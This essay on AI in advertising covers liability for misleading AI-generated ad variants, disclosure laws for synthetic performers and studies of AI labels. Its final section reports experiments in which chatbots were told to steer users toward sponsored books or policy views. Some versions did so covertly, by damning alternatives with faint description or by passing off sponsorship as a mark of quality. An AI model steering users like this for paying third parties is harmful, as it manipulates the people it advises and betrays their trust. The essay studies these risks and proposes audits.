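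The shopper can answer that the shop was negligent. People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen, and anyone who tells a system to maximise sales can foresee that it may produce a lie that sells. Taking care would also require little time. At a minute each, reading 1,000 versions would take nearly 17 hours, but someone could read the 50 that sell best in 50 minutes, before the shop spends most of its budget on them. Klenk treats manipulation as a form of negligence, but the shopper can make this complaint without accepting his definition.

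Negligence probably best explains what went wrong at the shoe shop, but it is harder to apply when no version makes a false claim. Suppose the cola company lets a system make a thousand films, and the most successful one sells mainly to lonely people after midnight. A careful reviewer could watch it and find nothing wrong. To judge the film, she would need to know who bought the cola and when, and have some view of whether it is acceptable to sell a drink that way.

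Intent still affects how much blame people deserve, and it can form after an ad is already running. Once someone at the shop knows that "almost gone" is false and keeps it because it sells, the shop is in the same position as the lumber seller in the 1934 case, whose mistake was innocent at first but who was wrong to keep profiting from it.

### Who answers for a misleading version

Neither the FTC nor the European authorities have to prove intent when an advertisement makes a false claim, so the owner could not escape liability by showing that software wrote the words. But the owner, the platform and perhaps an agency all had a part in the advertisement, and each can blame the others.

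The platforms' instructions leave most of the checking to the advertiser. Meta's guide makes advertisers responsible for previewing AI-generated versions and says Meta does not guarantee that suggested text is accurate. Under one of the procedures, a new advertisement stays paused until the advertiser has reviewed the text and switched it on. In *About text customization in Search campaigns*, Google tells advertisers to keep their websites accurate and lets them monitor the results. This division is reasonable up to a point, since a shop has information that Google lacks, such as how many shoes are in stock.

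It is much less reasonable if the advertiser doesn't know that anything has changed. In October 2026 the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta advertisements that nobody at the company had made. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that an account update had opted the company into a generative feature. The agency Exverus complained that Meta's tools had translated text and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled them. It withdrew live advertisements to remove the changes.

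Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, describes a case from the following month in which Meta's tools took discounts from a shop's website and put them in its advertisements, although the shop had copied an advertisement in which it had turned promotions off. The discounts were genuine, so customers were not necessarily misled. But the shop had decided not to advertise them there, and it had to find a second setting in a different part of Meta's software to keep them out.

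Meta had planned to put such risks on advertisers. Under earlier wording, advertisers were responsible for what Meta's AI produced when they chose to use it. New commercial terms would have made them "solely responsible" even for features that Meta itself switched on (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, citing *Adweek*). On 5 November Meta delayed the new terms indefinitely, leaving the existing ones in force (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

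Terms like these can settle which company pays for a mistake, but not which one wronged the shopper, who never agreed to them. That depends more on what each company knew and controlled. The shoe shop is responsible for the facts on its product page and for any version it had a fair chance to read. Meta is responsible for changes it makes unasked. It would also share responsibility for "almost gone" if it could see that such phrases kept winning in shop after shop, because no single shop could see that pattern. A platform could compare each winning version with the product page before showing it to another million people, and ask the shop for its stock level whenever a version tells shoppers to hurry.

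## AI-made people in advertisements, and labels that disclose them

Suppose an online shop uses AI to make three advertisements, none of which shows a real person. In one, a young woman walks through Paris in the shop's wool coat. In another, a woman in her fifties sits in a parked car and says to her phone's camera that a face cream cleared up her skin in two weeks. The third shows a wrinkled cheek "before" the cream and a smooth one "after".

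Many viewers will believe that all three advertisements show real people. James Dunn, whose research appears in MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, found that people with average face-recognition ability were only slightly better than chance at spotting AI-made faces. But under both American and European law, it also matters whether a false belief is likely to affect what people buy, and the three advertisements differ in this.

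### The coat, the cream and the cheek

Few people who buy the coat care whether the woman in Paris is real, but they do care how the coat hangs from the shoulders and where the hem falls, because they can't try it on. An ordinary photograph shows the coat on a real body, whereas software estimated the fit in the AI-made picture, perhaps from a photograph of the coat lying flat. If the estimate is too flattering, the buyer has a false belief about the coat itself. A caption such as "model is 178 cm tall and wears a medium" would make this worse, since nobody of that height has worn it. Buyers reasonably assume that somebody has, so the shop should check the picture against the coat on a real person or explain that the fit is an estimate.

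The woman in the car misleads buyers even if the cream is good, because her experience is the only reason to believe her. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice president of the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, says that a character who exists only on a screen "cannot have used a product". The label "AI-generated" is not a sufficient disclosure when an advertisement implies a human endorsement that does not exist, according to Protzmann's *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026), written for the NAD. According to the National Law Review, the FTC takes a similar view and would not let a virtual influencer announce "I love this coffee!"

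Suppose, though, that a real customer called Helen wrote the same praise in a review but doesn't want to appear on camera. Helen has had the experience she describes, so the shop could honestly show an AI character reading her words, provided it tells viewers that it is doing this. Otherwise they will think the clear skin on the screen is Helen's.

An invented expert is worse than an invented customer, because viewers also trust a qualification that nobody has. MediaPost reports that in July 2026 *The New York Times* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans on social media.

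The two cheeks mislead buyers most directly, since they look like proof of what the cream does. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) applies an old precedent, *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, to AI. In that case, a commercial appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the surface was a prop, and the US Supreme Court agreed that viewers were not seeing what they believed they were seeing. By the same reasoning, the cheeks would mislead people even if the cream did smooth wrinkles that well, because viewers would think they had seen it happen.

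### Actors, retouching and motor oil

Advertisers staged and altered images long before AI, so their defenders can fairly ask why AI should face special suspicion. Barata Mir (2026), in *The Use Of Generative Ai In Advertising*, compares AI tools with Photoshop, retouching with paint, and photographing motor oil instead of maple syrup or glue instead of milk. He points out that misleading advertisements are already unlawful, whatever tool produced them.

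This comparison works well for the woman in the coat. Nobody thinks a human model chose the coat herself or was photographed by chance while strolling through Paris. It works less well for the woman in the car. Audiences accept an actor who plays a worried father in an insurance commercial, but they have never accepted actors who pose as satisfied customers. Loeb & Loeb mention an FTC settlement over media hosts who discussed their experience with a product they had never used. The FTC considered this deceptive even though the hosts were human.

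Food photographers' tricks also become unacceptable when they misrepresent the product being sold. Using motor oil in place of syrup does no harm in a picture that sells pancakes, but in a picture that sells syrup it misleads people about how thick the syrup is. The NAD has applied similar reasoning to mascara advertisements, which it examined for lash inserts because viewers could reasonably think the mascara alone produced the effect.

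AI makes it easier for a company to deceive people in these ways. A company that wants forty fake customers can now generate them in an afternoon, whereas it used to need forty people willing to lie on camera, any of whom might later talk to a journalist.

### What the law requires in late 2026

New York's rule on synthetic performers took effect on 9 June 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), anyone who makes an advertisement for goods or services must "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer in it, if they actually know it contains one. A synthetic performer is a digital creation meant to look like a human performer, but not like any identifiable one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translations of a human performer, and advertisements for films,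 games and similar works that use the performer in the same way. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media that carry the advertisement are not liable. It seems that a shop isn't liable either if its advertising platform adds an artificial face without telling it. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the statute doesn't expressly let individuals sue, so enforcement probably falls to the state's attorney general.

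In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act regulates the same subject more broadly. Its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a late amendment deferred only a few of them, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Companies that use AI professionally must visibly label "deep fakes", meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Companies that supply AI systems must add a machine-readable mark to the systems' output. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for marking the output of systems already on the market, so both duties now apply. Deep fakes made before August need no label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

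The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 extend the term "deep fake", which usually suggests a forged video of a celebrity, to depictions of people who could plausibly exist. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* lists several of the Commission's examples from advertising. A product picture counts as a deep fake if it makes the product look better than it is. A real car in front of an AI-made landscape doesn't count, as long as the picture is not likely to mislead people about the car. A scene of mice arguing about cheese doesn't count either. The guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably follow them.

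China's labelling measures, described in *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026), took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require AI-generated images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

The table applies these rules to the shop's advertisements, with a radio version of the woman in the car added.

| Advertisement | New York | European Union | China |
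|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic model in a coat | Label | Label | Label |
| Synthetic customer on video | Label | Label | Label |
| Synthetic customer on the radio | No label | Spoken label | Label |
| Close-up of a cheek, before and after | Probably no label | Label | Label |

New York therefore requires a label on the coat advertisement, even though it may mislead nobody. It probably does not require one on the cheek advertisement, which misleads everyone who believes it, but other laws still prohibit that advertisement's false claim. The European Commission (2026) likewise states in its guidelines that a label should not influence whether content is judged illegal.

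### How often labels appear

On 22 October 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made media, published a count of AI labels in Facebook and Instagram advertisements. In September it had searched Meta's public ad archive for 509 companies and scanned 37,768 image and video files. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the software flagged 3,379 files, or 8.9 per cent, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of these came with advertising text that mentioned AI. Among the flagged files that Resemble classified by content, 70 per cent looked like real photographs or footage and 46 per cent showed a person.

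Resemble has a commercial interest in finding a lot of undisclosed AI, and the count depends on its own detector. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of genuine files, roughly 700 of the 3,379 would be genuine. But Resemble didn't scan the sound in most of the advertisements, so in those it would have missed a real face with an artificial voice.

The count also doesn't show how many companies broke the law. Resemble looked for disclosures in the text around the picture, but a company may print the label on the picture itself. Searching by company name also brought in advertisements from retailers, affiliates and scam pages. For most of the advertisements, nobody could establish where they had run, and an advertisement shown only in Texas needs no label under New York's rule. More than half of the flagged files that Resemble classified didn't show a person. Still, even if the detector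 was wrong about half the files, two disclosures would be very few, and shoppers will almost never learn from an advertisement's text that it uses AI.

### What a label does to buyers

Companies have a reason not to disclose their use of AI if labels put people off. In July 2026 Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee of the University of Mississippi published two experiments with emotional, AI-generated video advertisements. According to *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026), viewers who learned about the AI tended to find an advertisement eerier, which weakened their emotional response and made them like it less. The reaction was milder when AI suited the theme of the campaign. When it didn't, viewers were more likely to suspect the company of cutting costs. Choi and Magee measured opinions of the advertisements, not sales.

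The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) also warns that an AI-made picture of a hurt or hungry child can make people feel tricked. The charity in test advertisement D used a genuine photograph, but a charity might generate a child instead, to spare a real one from having her face on posters. The money would still help hungry children, but donors would wrongly think they had seen one of them. A caption explaining why the picture was artificial would correct this belief, and many donors would probably respect the reason.

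The loss from labelling looks larger in a field test by researchers at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that people clicked on fully AI-made advertisements up to 19 per cent more often than on those made by human experts. When a label disclosed the AI, clicks fell to 31.5 per cent below those for unlabelled human work, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both figures describe the same advertisements, for every 100 clicks on a human-made advertisement, the AI-made one got 119 without a label and 68.5 with one. The label would then have reduced clicks on the AI-made advertisement by about 42 per cent.

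Another test, by the research company MediaScience, showed 900 Americans video advertisements with one of four kinds of label or none, and found no significant decline in brand choice, memory or liking (EMARKETER, *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*). With perhaps 180 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a small effect, but probably not one of 42 per cent. The two studies measured different things, though. Someone deciding whether to click on a banner has almost no information besides the label, whereas someone who has watched a whole commercial has already formed an impression of the product.

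How a label explains the use of AI may matter as much as the disclosure itself. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes three studies in which more than 700 American women saw an invented fashion brand's advertisements featuring AI-made plus-size models. A label that only disclosed the use of AI made them like the brand less and made them less willing to buy from it. When the brand added one sentence saying that it had trained the AI only on licensed photographs of real people with diverse bodies, it did as well as brands that used no AI. This is useful to an honest company, but a dishonest one could print the same sentence, and shoppers couldn't check it.

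Disclosing the use of AI seems to reduce trust in the people who disclose it, even when disclosure is compulsory. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this effect for both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. Labels also don't necessarily protect readers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written messages about public policies persuaded 1,601 Americans about as much with a label as without one. This result may not apply to testimonials in advertisements, because a policy argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a customer's testimony is worthless if the customer doesn't exist.

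### The right to know and the cost of honesty

Supporters of labels can argue that buyers have a right to know what they are looking at, and that only the seller can tell them because buyers can't detect AI by eye. Some shoppers also care about more than the product, such as whether the shop pays human models. The New York bill, as quoted by MSK, gives the broader reason that synthetic performers used without notice undermine people's ability "to accurately distill fact from fiction". If shoppers learn that any face may be artificial, they will also start to doubt the real customers in advertisements.

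A right to know whether the models are AI-made is weaker than a right not to be misled about the coat being sold. A shopper may also want to know whether the photographer belonged to a union, but few people think the shop must volunteer this. Still, the shop must not lie if she asks, and a short label about the models costs little to print.

Opponents reply that labels penalise honest companies. If two shops use the same artificial model and only one admits it, the honest shop gets 68.5 clicks for every 119 that its rival gets, on the New York University figures. The rival risks a first penalty of only $1,000 in New York. Having no label may even help the rival, since *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that labels make people trust unlabelled inaccurate content more. If so, a "before and after" picture faked by hand in Photoshop would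 benefit too.

Whether the lost clicks are unfair depends on why people don't click. If they hold back because they now realise that nobody has worn the coat, the label has given them information they wanted, but if they wrongly conclude that the coat is badly made, it has misled them. The experiments can't fully separate these reactions, although the fashion studies suggest that people object partly to how they imagine the company made its pictures. The clicks that honest shops lose are a reason to enforce the rule against their rivals as well as a reason to drop it.

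The other objection is that a label doesn't show whether the claim is true. "Sponsored" at least shows that somebody paid for the message, while "AI" shows only which tool made it. A label can also be too broad to be of much use. Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and after photographers complained, Meta renamed it "AI info" in July 2024. The American advertising industry's association, the IAB (2026), recommends labels only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. This suits advertisers, but it also reserves the label for cases where it might change somebody's mind.

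A specific label, such as "computer-generated model; actual fit may differ", would be better for the coat than a general one because it gives shoppers the fact they need. No label is good enough for the invented customer or the smooth cheek, because an honest one would have to state that no customer praised the cream and that the picture doesn't show what it does. Authorities with few staff should pursue these two cases first, which they can do under the ordinary law of deception without having to prove that AI made the picture.

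## Paid recommendations inside AI chatbots

Suppose a homeowner asks her neighbour for a good roofer, and he recommends one who secretly pays him $50 for every customer he sends. Everything he says about the roofer may be true. But the homeowner trusted him because she assumed he would have named another roofer if that one were better. If he would have named this roofer whether or not another was better, his recommendation gives her no evidence about who is good.

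People who read an advertisement know that the seller paid for it, so they can treat its claims with caution. They are much less cautious about advice because they assume the adviser is on their side. A seller who secretly pays for a recommendation is therefore paying to avoid the buyer's usual caution.

A chatbot can mix advice and advertising in one sentence. Suppose a woman asks for a quiet dishwasher because her baby sleeps in the next room. The chatbot answers that, with a baby so close, it would choose a certain model that owners call almost silent. The remark about the baby responds to her problem, but the manufacturer may have paid for the choice of model. She could skip a sponsored entry on a page of search results and read the next one, but the chatbot's answer contains no separate ad to skip. She also can't tell whether it left out a quieter machine whose maker didn't pay.

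*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) divides commercial influence in chatbots into four tiers, each harder to observe than the last: naming a product, describing a whole category of products favourably, steering the user towards an action, and gradually shaping what the user wants. The later tiers are also harder to disclose, since a company can put a "Sponsored" label on a named dishwasher much more easily than on months of admiring remarks about expensive kitchens.

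### Which assistants carry advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertisements in the chatbot. Adults on the free plan and the cheap "Go" plan see advertisements, while people on more expensive plans don't. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. Each advertisement is labelled, appears apart from the answer and doesn't influence it. OpenAI picks advertisements based on the conversation's topic and sometimes the user's past chats, but it doesn't show those chats to advertisers. It shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics.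 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that the advertising models and code are separate from those that produce answers.

Other companies handle advertising differently, according to official documents that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026. Google shows advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Microsoft puts them below Copilot's answers, with a short explanation of how they relate to the conversation. Anthropic promises to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertisements and says that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. Qiu and Mei knew of no company that openly auctioned places in the wording of an answer.

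OpenAI defends its advertisements with a version of the matching argument. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the company points out that people tell ChatGPT what they want to achieve, what matters to them and what limits they face, so an advertisement can fit their needs. This is a good argument, since a shop that sees only which pages people visit has to guess at all three. Advertising also helps pay for a service that many people use for free. But a conversation about a baby's sleep may also reveal that the mother is exhausted, and a seller could exploit her exhaustion to get her to buy.

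*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has guardrails meant to keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises the question of how a system could recognise every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. A man who asks for the cheapest flight tonight because his mother is dying may appear to be asking only about travel.

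In September 2026 the company also started testing what OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. According to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, these agents appear to answer questions, recommend products and collect sales leads. The user knows she is dealing with a seller, but she is still in the app where she normally goes for advice, and the seller's agent talks much as her usual assistant does.

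### An experiment with sponsored books

The best evidence on how a persuasive chatbot can affect purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books and marked them as sponsored, so on average these were no better or worse than the others.

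Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot had four versions. The first showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

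Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a way that fits this experiment well:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it).

Because chance alone would lead people to a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, we can subtract 20 from each result.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Influence, in percentage points | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
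| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 6.8 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 41.2 | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.5 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 20.7 | 9.5% |

The detection score is the proportion of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most participants had a score of zero. With the plain persuading chatbot, only 22.3 per cent noticed any steering, but those who did were usually right about which books it promoted.

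Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the neutral chatbot did not do clearly better than the search page. The difference came from what the persuading models wrote. They praised nearly all the sponsored books and described them in 67 more words on average than the others. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way, and these tactics predicted choices better than praise did. Salvi and colleagues did not assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. Outright false claims were rare, so a ban on false advertising would have caught little of this persuasion.

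When the sponsored books were labeled, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. This sales pitch relied on Nelson's argument about heavy advertising, but it was baseless here because the software had picked the sponsored books at random.

### Why the labels did so little

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 12 points as well as no fall. Salvi and his co-authors tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled version, with new participants, so the two groups may have differed slightly. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

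The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, which seems plausible. A label on a thriller shows that somebody paid to promote it, but not that the chatbot called the book next to it "slow" because of that payment. To discount the advice properly, a reader would also have to distrust what the chatbot wrote about the unlabeled books.

The version that hid its intent persuaded fewer people than the other two versions designed to persuade, because the models toned down their tactics to avoid notice. If manipulation is hidden influence, this version was the clearest case of it. Its weaker effect doesn't refute that definition, which doesn't have to predict what works. But the definition leaves it unclear whether the labelled chatbot was manipulative, since that chatbot disclosed who had paid but not how it was steering people. Someone who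 worries only about secret sponsorship would overlook the labelled chatbot's method, which worked on more than half of the participants.

### Buyers who stood by their choice

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuading versions and by 1.2 points with search.

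A defender of paid recommendations can say that participants got a book they were happy with. They rated the chatbots above the search page, and most of those who wanted their book still wanted it after learning how it had been promoted to them. On Christman's account, a desire is a person's own if they would not reject how it developed, and few of these readers seemed to reject how theirs had developed.

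A critic can answer that the swap measured how people felt about the book, not how they felt about the way they had come to choose it. A reader may resent the chatbot's tricks and still prefer a novel to a dollar. The fall of 5 points also suggests that some people did object, even though they had almost nothing at stake.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction, which is more than the defender needs to show. The results don't support that conclusion very well. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most participants in every version preferred a single dollar to the book they had chosen. Persuasion didn't make people value their choice less, but most don't seem to have valued it much in the first place. People may be easy to steer between novels they have never heard of because they don't care which one they get.

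We can't assume that a chatbot could steer 61 per cent of people to a particular mortgage. Participants in the book study spent none of their own money, took part in one short session, and had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. A family choosing a mortgage would probably check a second source. But choosing the wrong mortgage costs far more than choosing the wrong book, so a much smaller effect could do much more harm.

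The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so buyers may have fared better in the experiment than they would in a real market. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which a majority of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only mildly encouraged it. A passenger who takes that flight may be content with it as long as she doesn't find out about the cheaper one.

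### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A political experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave a much more reassuring result. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

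Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention, even after the researchers added site features that encouraged talk about the economy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave the chatbot more chances were not more persuaded. A typical covert mention was also short, at 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 for an open one.

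Shopping gives a chatbot better opportunities to persuade than politics does. A woman who asks for a dishwasher has raised the subject herself, probably has no settled opinion about dishwashers, and may buy one within minutes, before any effect fades. So the political result doesn't show that covert recommendations would fail, and in the book experiment they roughly doubled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. The political result is better evidence against the fear that chatbots will quietly change what people want over months, though Velez and colleagues studied only one topic for eight weeks.

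### Separating advertisements from answers

If labels don't do enough, chatbots could instead keep paid persuasion out of their answers. The book experiment supports this, since sponsored books gained little when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring chatbots to separate paid persuasion from their answers. OpenAI's published design goes further than the experiment's neutral chatbot, because it puts advertisements below the answer instead of among the recommendations.

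The same company still owns both the advertising system and the answering system. If advertisements earned more under an answer about buying a new dishwasher than under one about cleaning the filter in the old one, the company would profit from answers that lean towards buying, even if no advertiser could change a word of them. NYU Stern raises the same worry about models trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but users can't check this from the answers they get.

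Separation also doesn't address Sponsored Agents, which persuade people in their own conversations. They are more like the labelled chatbot in the experiment than an ordinary advertisement. Users choose to click, which makes these agents more defensible, but participants in the experiment also knew in advance that their chatbot would promote certain books.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. A similar duty for AI assistants would forbid them to recommend a product because someone had paid for the recommendation, even if the payment was disclosed. It would also apply when a company's assistant favours the company's own products, where there is no outside sponsor to disclose.

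A duty of loyalty fits the neighbour's case better than a disclosure rule. If he tells the homeowner about the $50, he no longer deceives her, but she still doesn't have an adviser who would tell her about a better roofer.

The duty of loyalty should govern the reasons for a recommendation, not its result, because a court could not decide which dishwasher is best for a particular buyer. An assistant could recommend a noisy machine without breaching the duty, as long as payment did not influence the choice. If free assistants need advertising, a company can sell space below an answer without selling the answer itself, just as a doctor's waiting room can carry advertisements for toothpaste. The duty could not cover a Sponsored Agent, which works for the seller, so the agent would have to make that clear throughout the conversation, not only on the button that opens it.

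Anthropic's promise comes close to such a duty for Claude, but Anthropic could withdraw it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort".

### Outside audits

Companies currently offer their own measurements as reassurance. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is poor evidence that answers are independent, because people who don't notice they are being steered have no reason to lose trust. In the political experiment, users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they trusted it about as much as other users did.

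Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion, since it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An auditor could ask an assistant to recommend running shoes 1,000 times before a brand starts paying and 1,000 times after. If the brand's share of recommendations rose from 20 to 26 per cent, the increase would be about three times the standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the brand might have released a better shoe that month. To rule this out, the auditor would need to see the assistant's instructions and the company's payment records, which is why Salvi and colleagues call for audits of both instructions and behaviour.

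Some outside research has begun. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on the free and cheap plans. This could show whether the advertisements reach vulnerable users, but checking whether payment changes the chatbot's answers requires separate research.

Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This would make sense if the models steer people partly by describing the alternatives badly, because a table gives a cheap flight the same columns as an expensive one. A table can't help if the chatbot leaves the cheap flight out.
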